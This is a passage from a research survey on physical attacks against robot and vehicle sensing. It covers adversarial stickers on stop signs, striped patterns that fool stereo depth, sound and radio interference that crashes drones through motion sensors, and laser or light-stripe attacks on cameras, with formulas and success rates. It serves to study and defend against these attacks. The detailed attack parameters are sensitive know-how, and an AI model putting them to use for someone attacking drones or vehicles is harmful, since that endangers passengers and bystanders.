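Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to full-sized road signs. They suspected that computed transformations miss some physical effects, so they also averaged over photographs of real signs at different distances and angles. A mask limited the changes to a few areas shaped like graffiti. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, the penalty was the product of its distances from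 all printable colours, which is zero if the colour is printable.

Black and white stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Stickers succeeded against another classifier in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames. The researchers had trained both classifiers themselves, and each received images already cropped to the sign.

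A robot has to find a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that ordinary detectors still recognised these signs in data shared by the attack's creators. Later that year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, explained that cropping by hand poorly imitates how a detector chooses its boxes. They also fooled detectors by averaging gradients over frames from videos of approaching stop signs. A tiny change was enough for a single image, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign heavily.

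They stuck three such patterns on a real stop sign and drove past. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third and most extreme was more effective, though they noted that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped. The stickers that Evtimov and colleagues used against detectors, described in the first section, are further evidence that such attacks are possible. The doubters were right that changes of viewpoint defeat many faint patterns, but wrong to expect physical attacks to be a mere curiosity.

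A large adversarial pattern can look like ordinary damage. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on photographs of damaged traffic signs and searched its output for cracks, dirt and peeling paint that cause a wrong label. The resulting patterns fooled classifiers in digital and physical tests. Adding them to a classifier's training data also helped it classify signs with real damage, which suggests that the attack exploits a weakness that weather alone could expose.

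### What printing and light do to a pattern

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much of a patch's effect is lost when it is printed and viewed through a camera. They computed patches to hide five objects, including a cup and a small model car, from two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch inserted digitally, and 0.90 with it printed and stuck on the object, so printing removed more than three-quarters of the effect.

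To find out why, they compared three digital patches with photographs of their prints taken by three cameras. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, but this counts even a difference of one brightness level out of 255. When the same cameras photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds, an average of 78.26% of pixels differed between consecutive pictures. The size of the differences is more informative, with the largest change at any pixel averaging 221 levels for the prints and 75 for the repeated photographs.

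Biton and colleagues attribute the mismatch in the prints mainly to colour, which was inaccurate even from an industrial printer, and the differences between repeated photographs to noise from the environment. Their design does not fully separate these causes because they had to photograph the prints, so the 99.34% also includes camera noise and lighting. Colour error probably weakens the attack more, because a printer that cannot produce a colour removes part of the pattern, while random noise barely moves an image toward or away from the decision boundary, as explained in the previous section.

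They tested room lighting separately, with patches that a projector cast onto the model car. Quadrupling the light reduced the median drop in the detector's confidence from 12.7% to 8.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Distance had a much larger effect, with a median drop of under 1% at 0.5 metres and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed the car even without a patch, so it was probably already close to failing at 1.5 metres. Surface colour also mattered, as projected patches eliminated the detector's confidence on white, light grey and yellow cups but reduced it by only 45% on a blue one.

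The researchers also used the projector to design patches. A camera photographed each version on the object, and the program used the photo to adjust the next version, so the optimisation accounted for the real colours and lighting. One detector's confidence in a stop sign fell to 0 with a projected patch, compared with 1.00 with a printed one. The comparison favours the projector because its light changed the image about four times as much as the printed patches did, measured by Euclidean length. The approach needs a stationary object and a clear line of sight to it.

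A patch can also be displayed on a phone screen instead of printed. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, did this to stop a face-recognition camera from identifying the phone's user. They argued that keeping the pattern smooth matters less on a screen, but on the real camera, smoothed patches worked in 56% of trials and unsmoothed ones in 48%. With only five volunteers, the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the finer detail in the unsmoothed patches helped.

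### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Some patterns can mislead a robot that uses no neural network at all. A stereo camera estimates distance with two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. The distance is

Z = f·B / s,

where B is the separation of the lenses, f the focal length in pixels and s the shift in pixels. To find s, the software takes a small piece of the left image and looks for the best match along the same row of the right image.

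Suppose f·B is 100 and an obstacle stands 10 metres away, so the correct shift is 10 pixels. If the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the piece also matches at shifts of 5 and 15 pixels, which correspond to distances of 20 and 6.7 metres. In perfect images all three matches would be equally good, but real cameras record the stripes slightly differently through each lens, which can make a wrong match score best. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the vulnerability to how stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration.

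Simple repeating patterns gave an attacker fine control over the estimated distance, without any machine learning. They affected two widely used matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The self-driving software in the vehicle behind it estimated that part of the vehicle ahead was closer than it was, and half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking. In simulation, the attack also worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. Fences and other regular structures can cause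 similar errors without an attacker.

Neural networks for stereo vision probably share the weakness because they face the same matching problem. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that printed patches misled both neural networks and a traditional matching method. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that repeated textures deceived stereo networks in digital tests but that plain repetition worked poorly on a physical patch, so they also optimised the intervals between the textures.

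This attacker controls few variables, perhaps only the width and position of the stripes. The attack works because several distances fit the images of the striped area almost equally well. More accurate matching would not remove that ambiguity, but software could detect it and treat the distance as unknown.

### Scratched lenses

He and colleagues studied an attack on the camera itself that looks like ordinary wear. A scratch on a lens cover scatters light from a small bright source, such as a headlight, into a streak across the image. The scratch determines the streak's direction, and the light's position determines where along that line the streak appears. An attacker chooses only the angle and offset of each scratch and cannot adjust them afterwards, so two scratches give four degrees of freedom.

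The researchers searched for scratches that would place a streak over a vehicle and change the distance a neural network estimates from a single image. On recorded night-time driving scenes, the most effective scratches made vehicles appear 32% closer with one network and 36% farther away with another. Random scratches shifted the estimates by at most 8% on average, so most of the effect came from choosing the scratches, though accidental damage could also cause errors. On scenes and vehicles not used in the search, the chosen scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect, depending on the network, time of day and direction of the shift.

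The physical test compared distance estimates from two cameras mounted together, one behind a clean cover and the other behind a scratched one. In the strongest daytime case, a car that appeared about 20 metres away through the clean cover appeared about 26 metres away through the scratched one. At night with the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%. When headlights pointed straight at the cameras, glare in the scratched view completely hid the car from a detector that usually found it in the clean view.

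These scratches work only with a suitable light source and within a limited range of viewing angles and distances. They also transferred better between depth-estimating networks than between object detectors, which tended to miss the vehicle instead of misjudging its distance in the intended direction. Even with a scratch over only one of its two lenses, a commercial stereo camera measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away.

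## Sound and radio waves: false readings from motion sensors

A drone or a balancing robot stays upright by measuring its own movement many times a second with a gyroscope and an accelerometer. The accelerometer measures acceleration, including the effect of gravity. Manufacturers often combine the two sensors in one chip, called an inertial measurement unit. Sound can shake the moving parts of these sensors, and radio waves can garble their readings on the way to the robot's computer. Motion sensors are not supposed to respond to sound or radio waves, whereas printed patterns mislead a camera with visible light, which it was built to receive.

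### How sound moves a motion sensor

Small robots generally use MEMS sensors (short for micro-electro-mechanical systems), silicon chips with microscopic moving parts. In a MEMS accelerometer, a tiny mass sits on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind and the springs stretch. Electrodes measure the displacement u of the mass, and Newton's and Hooke's laws give the acceleration:

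a = −k·u/M,

where k is the stiffness of the springs and M is the mass. The electrodes register any displacement, whatever caused it, so a sound wave that pushes the mass also produces a reading.

In a gyroscope, the mass constantly vibrates back and forth. When the chip turns, the Coriolis effect pushes the mass sideways, and the sensor calculates the rate of turn from this movement. Sound can also push the mass sideways.

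Most sounds are far too weak to matter. However, a mass on springs has a natural frequency, like a child's swing, and small pushes at that frequency add up to a large movement. Engineers call this resonance. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, model the reading of an accelerometer under such a sound as

ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₁A₀ cos(2πFt + φ).

Here s(t) is the true acceleration, F is the frequency of the sound and φ is its phase, the point in the cycle at which it starts. A₀ is the strength of the sound, and A₁ measures how much of it moves the mass, with a maximum of 1 at resonance. To check the model, the researchers shook an accelerometer on a vibrating platform while switching a tone on and off above it. The sensor's output was the sum of the platform's movement and the movement caused by the tone.

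Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Injected and Delivered* that an attacker can inject only a regular wave that averages to zero, because the mass swings at the frequency of the sound. The electronics that process the signal determine whether this wave becomes rapid noise, a slow swing or a constant error.

### Out-of-band vulnerabilities

Xiao and colleagues call the security risk from out-of-band signals an out-of-band vulnerability, and divide these signals into two types. Out-of-range signals are of the physical kind the sensor is meant to measure but have the wrong strength or frequency, while cross-field signals are of a different physical kind. For example, a laser of varying brightness is a cross-field signal that can make a microphone record a voice, because the light heats part of the microphone and the heat causes movement that produces a voltage.

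Many attacks involve both cross-field and out-of-range signals. Yan and colleagues separate the steps that get a signal into a sensor from the steps that shape it once it is inside. Sound enters a gyroscope as a cross-field signal and produces a voltage. The amplifier and converter are designed for voltage signals, but this one may be too strong or too fast for them, which makes it out-of-range from that point on.

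Resonance is one way in, and wires are another. Any conductor picks up radio waves, most strongly when its length L is about a quarter of the wavelength:

L ≈ c/(4f),

where c is the speed of light and f is the frequency. For a wire 25 centimetres long, this gives 300 million cycles per second. Xiao and colleagues note that radio waves rarely disturb MEMS sensors directly, and suggest that this is because the parts inside measure only micrometres, far less than the wavelength of ordinary radio interference. The circuit boards and cables around the sensor are much larger.

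Four imperfections inside the sensor can shape the signal. The first is saturation. An amplifier has a maximum output c, so its output f(x) equals c for every input x above some limit x_max. If the amplifier cuts off the peaks and troughs of a wave equally, the average stays at zero. If it cuts off one side more than the other, the average shifts. For example, if four successive values of the wave are 0, 3, 0 and −3, and the amplifier's output cannot exceed 2, the values become 0, 2, 0 and −3, with an average of −0.25. A filter that removes fast oscillations will let this average through, and the sensor will output a constant acceleration that does not exist.

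Nonlinearity has a similar effect on weaker signals. The output of a real circuit is never exactly proportional to its input, so

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

If x is a wave v·sin(ωt), the squared term becomes

a₂v²/2 − (a₂v²/2)·cos(2ωt).

The first part is a constant offset. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain that the even powers in the series produce it, and that protective diodes at the converter's input can also cause one. If an attacker slowly varies the strength v of a fast wave, the offset varies with it, so the circuit behaves like a simple radio receiver.

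Filters are imperfect too. An ideal low-pass filter would remove everything above a cutoff frequency f_c, so its response H(f) would be zero for all f > f_c. A real filter's response falls gradually, so a strong signal just above the cutoff is weakened but still gets through.

Whatever remains reaches the analog-to-digital converter, which can turn a fast wave into a slow one. This is aliasing, and the apparent frequency is

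f_alias = |f − k·f_s|,

where f_s is the number of readings per second and k is the whole number nearest to f/f_s.

### Aliasing and clock drift

Suppose a robot reads a sensor 100 times a second while a sound makes the sensor vibrate at 1,003 Hz (cycles per second). The vibration completes 10.03 cycles between readings. The ten whole cycles don't show up in the readings, because each one brings the mass back to where it was. Each reading is therefore only 0.03 of a cycle further along than the last. After 100 readings, or one second, the vibration appears to have completed three cycles, so the robot records it as 3 Hz.

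This result depends on the clock that times the readings, and no clock is perfect.

| Clock | Readings per second | What the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 3 Hz |
| 0.1% fast | 100.1 | 2 Hz |
| 0.3% fast | 100.3 | A constant value |
| 0.4% fast | 100.4 | 1 Hz, with the cycle running backwards |

The sound is the same in every row of the table, but a clock error of 0.1% changes the apparent frequency by a third. Tu and colleagues prove that if the true frequency is close to n times the sampling rate, a change of Δf_s in the sampling rate changes the apparent frequency by −n·Δf_s. In the table n is 10, but in an example they give for gyroscopes it is 100, so a clock error of 0.005% shifts the apparent frequency by 1 Hz. When they tracked a phone's gyroscope for three hours, the frequency that would have produced a constant reading varied by about 10 Hz. It tended to fall as the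 phone ran, possibly because the phone was warming up.

Even a constant false reading is hard for an attacker to maintain. Its value depends on where in the wave's cycle the sensor takes its readings, which the attacker does not know. It may be the full strength of the wave in either direction, or zero. If the apparent frequency is even 0.1 Hz away from zero, a false reading at its peak falls to zero in 2.5 seconds and reaches the opposite extreme after 5.

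A sound played at a fixed pitch and volume produces a false reading that changes strength and direction as the clock drifts. In a digital adversarial example, by contrast, a pixel that the attacker sets to 200 stays at 200, and the attacker can compute its effect on the model in advance.

### Experiments with sound

Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested 15 types of MEMS gyroscope. They fixed each one in a sound-absorbing chamber, played single tones from a consumer loudspeaker ten centimetres away, and took 1,000 readings at each tone. A motionless gyroscope should give nearly constant readings, so they looked for tones that increased the spread of the readings. Seven types responded, and in the strongest case the spread grew 31-fold. The other eight may not be immune, because the data sheets for five of them list resonances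 that the test did not detect.

The researchers then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and mounted a small speaker on each. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its motor commands jumped between their lowest and highest values while the sound played. In a simulation that used recorded gyroscope data, 37% of the disturbance was enough to swing every motor's command across its full range. The other drone kept flying normally. Its gyroscope resonated only for rotation about the vertical axis, which the drone also measured with a magnetometer, an electronic compass.

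The experiment showed that sound can bring down a drone, but the speaker travelled with the drone. Son and colleagues calculated that a much more powerful source would work from tens of metres away, but did not test this. Jeong, Kim and colleagues later studied the same attack in *Un-Rocking Drones* (2023), using a laboratory testbed and a flight simulator. They followed the disturbance from the sensor's mechanical structure through its sampling and driver software to the flight controller.

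A strong disturbance is enough to crash a drone, but Trippel and colleagues asked whether an attacker could also choose the sensor's reading. They played tones at 40 accelerometers, two each of 20 models from five manufacturers, and counted a model as affected if the average or the spread of its readings changed by at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. The spread changed in 15 models, which they attribute to weak filters, and the average changed in 13, which they attribute to clipping in the amplifier. Some models had both flaws. Both copies of each model behaved alike, so an attacker could prepare using another copy of the target's sensor. Most of the unaffected models were larger.

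To demonstrate control, the researchers made the readings trace the word "WALNUT". On sensors with a weak filter, they played a sound at a whole multiple of the sampling rate, so that it appeared as a constant reading, and varied the sound to draw the letters. Control lasted one or two seconds on the digital accelerometers, all of which took readings at slightly uneven intervals. It lasted tens of seconds on analog accelerometers connected to a more accurate converter, because a precise clock made the attack easier. On sensors with a clipping amplifier, the sampling rate did not matter, and the attacker could keep control indefinitely.

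They also steered a toy car that is controlled by tilting a phone. They played a music file through the phone's own speaker, and the sound produced false tilt readings in the phone's accelerometer. But in the main tests the researchers had two advantages that an attacker outside a robot lacks. The sensors lay exposed on a table, and the researchers could watch the readings as they adjusted the sound.

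Tu and colleagues tested finished products without opening them or reading their sensors. They accepted that clock drift would turn any constant false reading into an oscillation, and looked for a way to make the resulting errors in the calculated heading accumulate. A robot calculates its heading by adding up measured rates of turn, so a false oscillation of constant strength turns the calculated heading one way for half of each cycle and back for the other half, leaving no net change.

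Their first method is to play the sound loudly while the false rotation goes in the desired direction and quietly while it goes the other way. Over a full cycle the average false rate of turn is

(A_high − A_low)/π,

or about 0.32 A if the attacker silences the unwanted half completely. The other method alternates between two tones, one just above a multiple of the sampling rate and one just below it. In the example of the sensor read 100 times a second, these could be 1,001 and 999 Hz. Both appear as 1 Hz, but their cycles run in opposite directions. If the attacker switches tones whenever the false rotation is about to change sign, the wave turns back and never crosses zero. The average is then 2A/π, or about 0.64 A.

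Tu and colleagues used the volume method on a motionless phone and produced a calculated rotation of 1,008 degrees in about 25 seconds. The average rate was 15% of the peak, about half of what the formula predicts. Switching tones on another phone produced 372 degrees in the same time, with an average rate of 58% of the peak, close to the prediction. The total was smaller because that phone's gyroscope responded much more weakly.

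Researchers tested the effect of sound on 25 products, including scooters, camera stabilisers, virtual-reality headsets and phones. Sound affected 23 of them, and the researchers could steer 17. They could not see the sensor readings, so they watched how each device reacted and adjusted the sound by hand. Gyroscopes gave them more control than accelerometers did, probably because most devices calculate their orientation mainly from the gyroscope and use the accelerometer only to correct it slowly.

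Two of the products were small self-balancing robots. One sped up in the direction of the false rotation. The other's gyroscope did not respond to the sound, but interference with its accelerometer made the robot stop working and fall over. The scooters are weaker evidence about moving machines because the researchers lifted their wheels off the ground. The motors turned in response to the false tilt. On the road, this would have changed the scooter's real tilt, but with the wheels lifted it could not.

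### Radio interference with the sensor's data link

Sound attacks have to match the resonance of each type of sensor, and a cheap plastic cover can block them. For these reasons, in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) instead disturbed the link that carries the sensor's readings to the drone's control board.

The link carries each reading as a string of bits. In a common design, one line carries the data and another carries clock pulses that indicate when to read each bit. A radio wave induces extra voltage in these lines. If the voltage on the data line crosses the threshold between 0 and 1, the board reads the wrong bit. A false clock pulse can make it read one bit twice, which shifts all the following bits.

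The size of the resulting error depends mainly on which bit is wrong and has little to do with the strength of the radio wave. Gyroscope readings are commonly 16-bit numbers, so an error in the last bit changes the reading by 1, while an error in the first bit changes it by 32,768, half the full range. Interference too weak to flip a bit has no effect, so the link fails suddenly rather than gradually as the interference gets stronger.

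Jang and colleagues first interfered with the lines by wire. Blocking a line stopped communication and left the board with meaningless values, while adding a disturbing signal made the readings jump about. They then produced similar errors by radio. Wrapping the sensor and its wires in aluminium foil did not prevent the errors, but covering part of the control board did, which showed that the board was acting as the antenna. Tests with five types of board and six types of sensor confirmed this. The most disruptive frequency depended mainly on the board and hardly at all on the sensor.

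In a flight simulation, a drone hovering at 5.61 metres hit the ground 1.07 seconds after the interference began. A dropped stone would fall that far in the same time, so the simulated drone must have lost almost all useful lift at once. The researchers also built a real drone and mounted it in a frame that let it rotate but not crash. With the transmitter switched on up to 2.4 metres away, at least one rotor stopped and the drone flipped over. In their recordings, the motor commands went wrong within 0.025 seconds of the first corrupted reading.

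The evidence on commercial drones is less direct. Jang and colleagues disturbed the data links of two commercial control boards on a laboratory bench, using 47 and 98 times as much power as the hobby boards required, but did not crash a commercial drone in flight. A note on the project's website, *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, explains why. Regulations confine such strong transmissions to a shielded chamber, which also blocks satellite positioning. Without satellite positioning, one drone could not hover, and the other needed a height of at least 15 metres. Jang and colleagues extrapolated from the bench tests and a calculation of the power needed to claim that the attack would bring down these drones from a distance.

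### Comparison with a changed pixel

Sound and radio interference can add a constant bias or an oscillation to a motion sensor's readings, or cause data loss. These errors have very different effects on the calculated heading. A false oscillation with a peak of A degrees per second and an apparent frequency of f hertz makes the calculated heading swing over a range of A/(πf) degrees. The table compares errors that all peak at 5 degrees per second.

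| False reading | Likely cause | Error in heading |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | Clipped amplifier | 50 degrees after ten seconds, and growing |
| Oscillation at 3 Hz | Aliasing | Swings over about 0.5 degrees |
| Oscillation at 0.1 Hz | Aliasing close to a multiple of the sampling rate | Swings over about 16 degrees |
| Lost or garbled data | Radio interference with the link | Unpredictable |

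A fast oscillation barely affects the heading, but it can still crash a drone, because the part of the flight controller that keeps the drone level responds to the rate of turn itself.

An inertial measurement unit typically outputs only six values at a time (three rates of turn and three accelerations), while an image has many thousands. The attacker changes a few of the six by a large amount, and the effect builds up over many readings.

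These attacks often target a controller that contains no learned model. Son and colleagues examined their drones' software and found that it calculates motor commands with a fixed formula from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. This controller has no decision boundary with unexpected weak spots to exploit, and it responds correctly to the readings it receives, so better training would not help. Without computing a gradient, an attacker can move the machine by causing a sensor error that is large enough and lasts long enough.

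If a robot does feed its motion readings to a neural network, the attacker's lack of control matters less than it does with images. By the √(d/m) law from the second section, the penalty for controlling only one random pattern is a factor of 388 for a colour image, but only √6, or about 2.4, for a reading of six values. This assumes a linear model that takes one reading at a time. A network that also uses earlier readings has more inputs, so the factor is larger.

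### Tests since 2025

*Banshee* (2026) extends sound attacks to robots that use learned vision. It describes an attack on a drone's gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps its camera steady. Sound causes false readings in the gimbal's gyroscope, the gimbal moves to correct a rotation that never happened, and the drone's tracking software can switch to a different object. The camera correctly records whatever it is pointing at, so an image filter has no altered pixels to remove. The attack succeeds less often if the tracking software compensates for camera movement.

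*Siren Song* (2025) reports successful sound attacks on the accelerometers of virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, which use motion sensors to work out the wearer's position. It uses the sensor model that Trippel and colleagues published eight years earlier, so the basic weakness has persisted in newer products. But a headset has no motors, so the result shows only that the position estimate can go wrong.

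For humanoid robots, the argument is mostly by analogy. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) warns that interference with motion sensors could make a humanoid lose its balance and fall, but the studies it cites, by Son and colleagues and by Trippel and colleagues, did not test humanoids. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), another survey, describes resonant sound as a particularly dangerous way to falsify motion readings and lists humanoid walking among the uses of these sensors. The concern is reasonable, since a two-legged robot has to correct its balance constantly, and one of the wheeled balancing robots that Tu and colleagues tested did fall over. However, a walking robot can also estimate its posture from its joint angles and the contact of its feet with the ground. How much this protects it depends on how heavily its controller relies on each sensor,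 which cannot be determined from tests on drones.

### Automated testing for sensor flaws

Manufacturers' ordinary tests can easily miss these weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues explain that such tests mostly measure how accurately a sensor reads the signals it is meant to receive. Tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies, and data sheets do not list the flaws that remain. Security researchers have generally found these flaws by hand, trying one tone or radio frequency after another.

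*PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for attack signals by adapting fuzzing, a software testing method in which a program generates unusual inputs and checks for faults. The system sends sound, laser light or electromagnetic waves at a sensor and records its output. The number of possible signals is infinite, so the system uses simple waves and varies their frequency, strength, phase and modulation, the properties that earlier attacks suggest are important.

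A software tester can see which parts of a program an input has reached, but someone testing a sensor can see only its readings. The system therefore compares features of the readings with those of an undisturbed sensor and sorts the differences into a limited number of categories. When a signal produces a new combination of categories, the system keeps that signal and tries variations on it, because different physical flaws should leave different patterns. For example, resonance makes an accelerometer's readings fluctuate, and asymmetric clipping shifts their average.

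The system found 46 vulnerabilities in 13 sensors of nine types, six of them previously undisclosed. It found more flaws, and more kinds of flaw, than a manual frequency sweep did in the same time. But its readings do not always reveal the cause. A constant offset can come from a clipped amplifier or from aliasing, and an engineer needs to know which, because a more accurate clock would not fix clipping and would make aliasing easier to exploit.

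## Light, sound and radio interference in cameras

An engineer can often tell what disturbed a camera by looking at its picture, because light, sound, radio waves and heat act on different parts of the camera and cause different kinds of faults. In a motion sensor, by contrast, different causes can produce the same false reading.

| Cause | Fault in the image | What the attacker can set |
|---|---|---|
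| Strong steady light | White areas without detail | Brightness, direction and duration |
| Rapidly changing light on a rolling shutter | Horizontal coloured stripes | Colour, brightness and height of the stripes |
| Sound acting on image stabilisation | Blur | Type and amount of blur |
| Radio interference with the data link | Discoloured or missing rows | Roughly how many strips appear |
| Pulsed light on a camera that merges several exposures | Dark, bright or low-contrast frames | Strength and rhythm of the pulses |
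| Heat source near a thermal camera | Faded people or false shapes | Temperature, shape and timing of the source |

### Saturation

A photodiode can hold only a limited charge, and the converter has a maximum output value, which is 255 in an 8-bit image. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a value of 120 and the wall behind it 90. If stray light adds 100 to both, they become 220 and 190, which still differ by 30. If it adds 200, both become 255, and the pedestrian's outline disappears and cannot be recovered from that image by later processing.

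A strong light can blind a camera, but it gives the attacker little control over what the model detects instead. Automatic exposure can also darken the rest of the scene, because the camera shortens its exposure to suit the bright light. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes a more precise attack, which projects patterns into the lens and uses automatic exposure and lens flare (reflections of a bright source inside the lens) to create false objects or alter real ones.

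### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, turned the bands that flickering lamps leave in rolling-shutter images into an attack. Let t_r be the delay between rows and t_e the exposure time. If the first row starts at time t_0, row y collects light from t_0 + (y − 1)t_r until t_e later. A lamp whose brightness f(t) varies between 0 and 1 contributes its average over that period:

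g(y) = (1/t_e) ∫ f(t) dt.

The brightness of a pixel in row y is then

I = I_amb + I_sig · g(y),

where I_amb is its brightness under the ordinary lighting and I_sig is what the attacker's lamp would add at full power.

Suppose an image has 1,000 rows, each row starts its exposure 20 microseconds after the one before, and the lamp lights up for 1 millisecond. With an exposure of 0.2 milliseconds, 40 rows receive the lamp's light for their whole exposure and about ten rows on each side receive it for part of theirs, so the picture shows a bright, soft-edged stripe 60 rows high. With an exposure of 5 milliseconds, the same flash affects 300 rows, but none receives the lamp's light for more than a fifth of its exposure, so the stripe is at most a fifth as strong.

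The lamp's contribution g(y) is the same across a whole row. With red, green and blue lights, the attacker controls at most three values per row, so a 224 by 224 image with d = 150,528 values gives the attacker at most m = 3 × 224 = 672 degrees of freedom. By the √(d/m) law, an attack limited to a random set of 672 patterns would need a perturbation about 15 times as large as a digital attack. Long exposures reduce the attacker's control further. If an exposure lasts as long as ten row delays, neighbouring rows share most of their light, and the attacker effectively controls about 22 bands instead of 224 rows. This lowers m to about 67 and raises the factor to about 47.

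The lamp can only add light, and it hardly brightens a black surface, which reflects very little. The attacker also does not know when the camera will start an image, so the stripes may appear at any height. Sayles and colleagues handled this with expectation over transformation, averaging over random starting times, viewpoints and colour errors. They did not need to keep the perturbation small because the lamp's light changed too fast for people to notice.

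They could make the classifier produce only some labels. For each object, they first ran a short search for any wrong label, then aimed for the unrelated labels that came up most strongly. In simulation, their best result was a coffee mug that the classifier labelled as perfume in 99% of trials. It labelled a rifle as binoculars in only 35%.

In the physical test, the classifier labelled a real mug as perfume in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different angles at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72% of 194 photographs at 1/750 of a second. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second, which is consistent with the stripe calculation. It also weakened as the ordinary lighting became stronger relative to the lamp. No single light signal worked across widely varying conditions, so the researchers computed a separate one for each lighting level.

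They expected such an attack to be used in dim or controlled indoor lighting, but cameras with automatic exposure usually use longer exposures in dim light, which blurs the stripes. The attack therefore needs a lamp bright enough to dominate the scene and keep the exposure short. The tests also used a classifier and a single prominent object. In simulation, the attack became less stable when the object filled less than about a tenth of the image.

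### Blur from image stabilisation

Many cameras stabilise their images by measuring their own shaking with a gyroscope and an accelerometer, then shifting the lens, the image sensor or the finished image the opposite way. Sound can make these motion sensors register false movement through the resonance described in the previous section. The stabiliser then corrects for that movement and blurs the picture, even though the camera is stationary.

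Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, worked out how the blur depends on the false readings. A false sideways acceleration a smears each point along a line of length

L = f·a·T²/(2u),

where T is the exposure time, u the distance to the object and f the focal length. A false roll at rate ω turns the picture through an angle

β = ωT,

so points far from the centre smear most. A false acceleration towards or away from the scene smears points outwards from the centre or inwards.

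With an exposure of 20 milliseconds, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an object 10 metres away, a false sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared produces a smear of only 0.2 pixels. A false roll of 60 degrees per second turns the picture by 1.2 degrees during the same exposure, which smears a point 500 pixels from the centre by about 10 pixels. False rotation is therefore much more damaging for distant objects and short exposures, at least if the stabiliser starts each exposure at rest, as in the formulas.

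Ji and colleagues used only four of the six outputs of an inertial measurement unit, the three accelerations and the roll, which gives an attacker four degrees of freedom. They left out the other two rotations because these would bring parts of the scene into view that the original image did not contain.

The researchers first applied ordinary photo-editing blur to driving photographs and ran YOLO V3 on them. The detector found a car with confidence 0.997 in a clear image and 0.919 after a slight horizontal blur, but missed it after a medium one. In another photograph, slight blur made the detector report a person, with confidence 0.902, where it had found nothing before. In a third, blur made it label a car as a bus. They selected these examples, which show that blur can cause such errors but not how often it does.

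The full attack uses Bayesian optimisation to find a useful blur, choosing each new trial based on the results so far. It needs the detector's confidence scores but not its parameters. It searches over only four numbers, which is much easier than searching over every pixel. Ji and colleagues reported that the attack could hide, create or alter objects in the output of four academic detectors and the detector in Apollo, a commercial driving system.

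### Patches that need a trigger

A printed patch can contain a detailed pattern but acts on every robot that passes, whereas a laser or loudspeaker can target one robot but produces only a crude fault. Two attacks combine these methods by using a patch that has little effect until an injected signal causes a particular fault in the image. TPatch (2023) uses sound to blur the image. L-HAWK (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a laser instead, which works from farther away.

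The laser shines into the camera in short pulses and leaves a coloured stripe across the image. The attacker can set the laser's colour and power, and its pulse timing determines the stripe's position and height. The attacker cannot control distance, angle, daylight or the vehicle's speed. Liu and colleagues therefore designed the patch and the stripe together. Their program first adjusts the patch so that it misleads the model under many stripes but is harmless without one. It then keeps the patch fixed, adjusts the laser settings, and repeats both steps.

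Light scattering inside the lens adds irregular ripples to the stripe. These ripples depend on the laser's angle and look quite different from the normally distributed noise that earlier work used to model them. Liu and colleagues measured them by subtracting images taken without the laser from images taken with it. In digital tests, a method that adjusted only the patch succeeded in 15.2% of cases. Designing the patch and stripe together raised this to 41.8%, and adding the measured ripples to make the camera model more accurate raised it to 94.4%.

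The main physical result is an average success rate of 91.9% for hiding and creating objects with the laser 50 metres from the vehicle, compared with 59% at 7 metres for TPatch. The patch was much closer than the laser, as the vehicle drove towards it from 15 metres away at 5 km/h. In stationary tests, the attack hardly worked when the patch was more than 12 metres from the camera, because the patch occupied too few pixels.

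The success rate also covers only the best 50 consecutive frames in a recording of about 300. The average for creating a false object was 83% over the best 50 frames but 44% over the best 150. As speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the laser became harder to aim, and success over all usable frames fell from 100% to 84% for hiding an object, from 85% to 52% for creating one, and from 69% to 32% for changing one object into another. In the stationary tests, most successes came with the laser within 30 degrees of the camera's viewing direction.

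In digital tests, a green stripe hid stop signs more often than a red one did, while a red stripe was better at creating false ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detector associates red with stop signs. They also tested the attack on a small robot programmed to halt at stop signs and reported an average success rate above 80%.

### Radio interference with the data link

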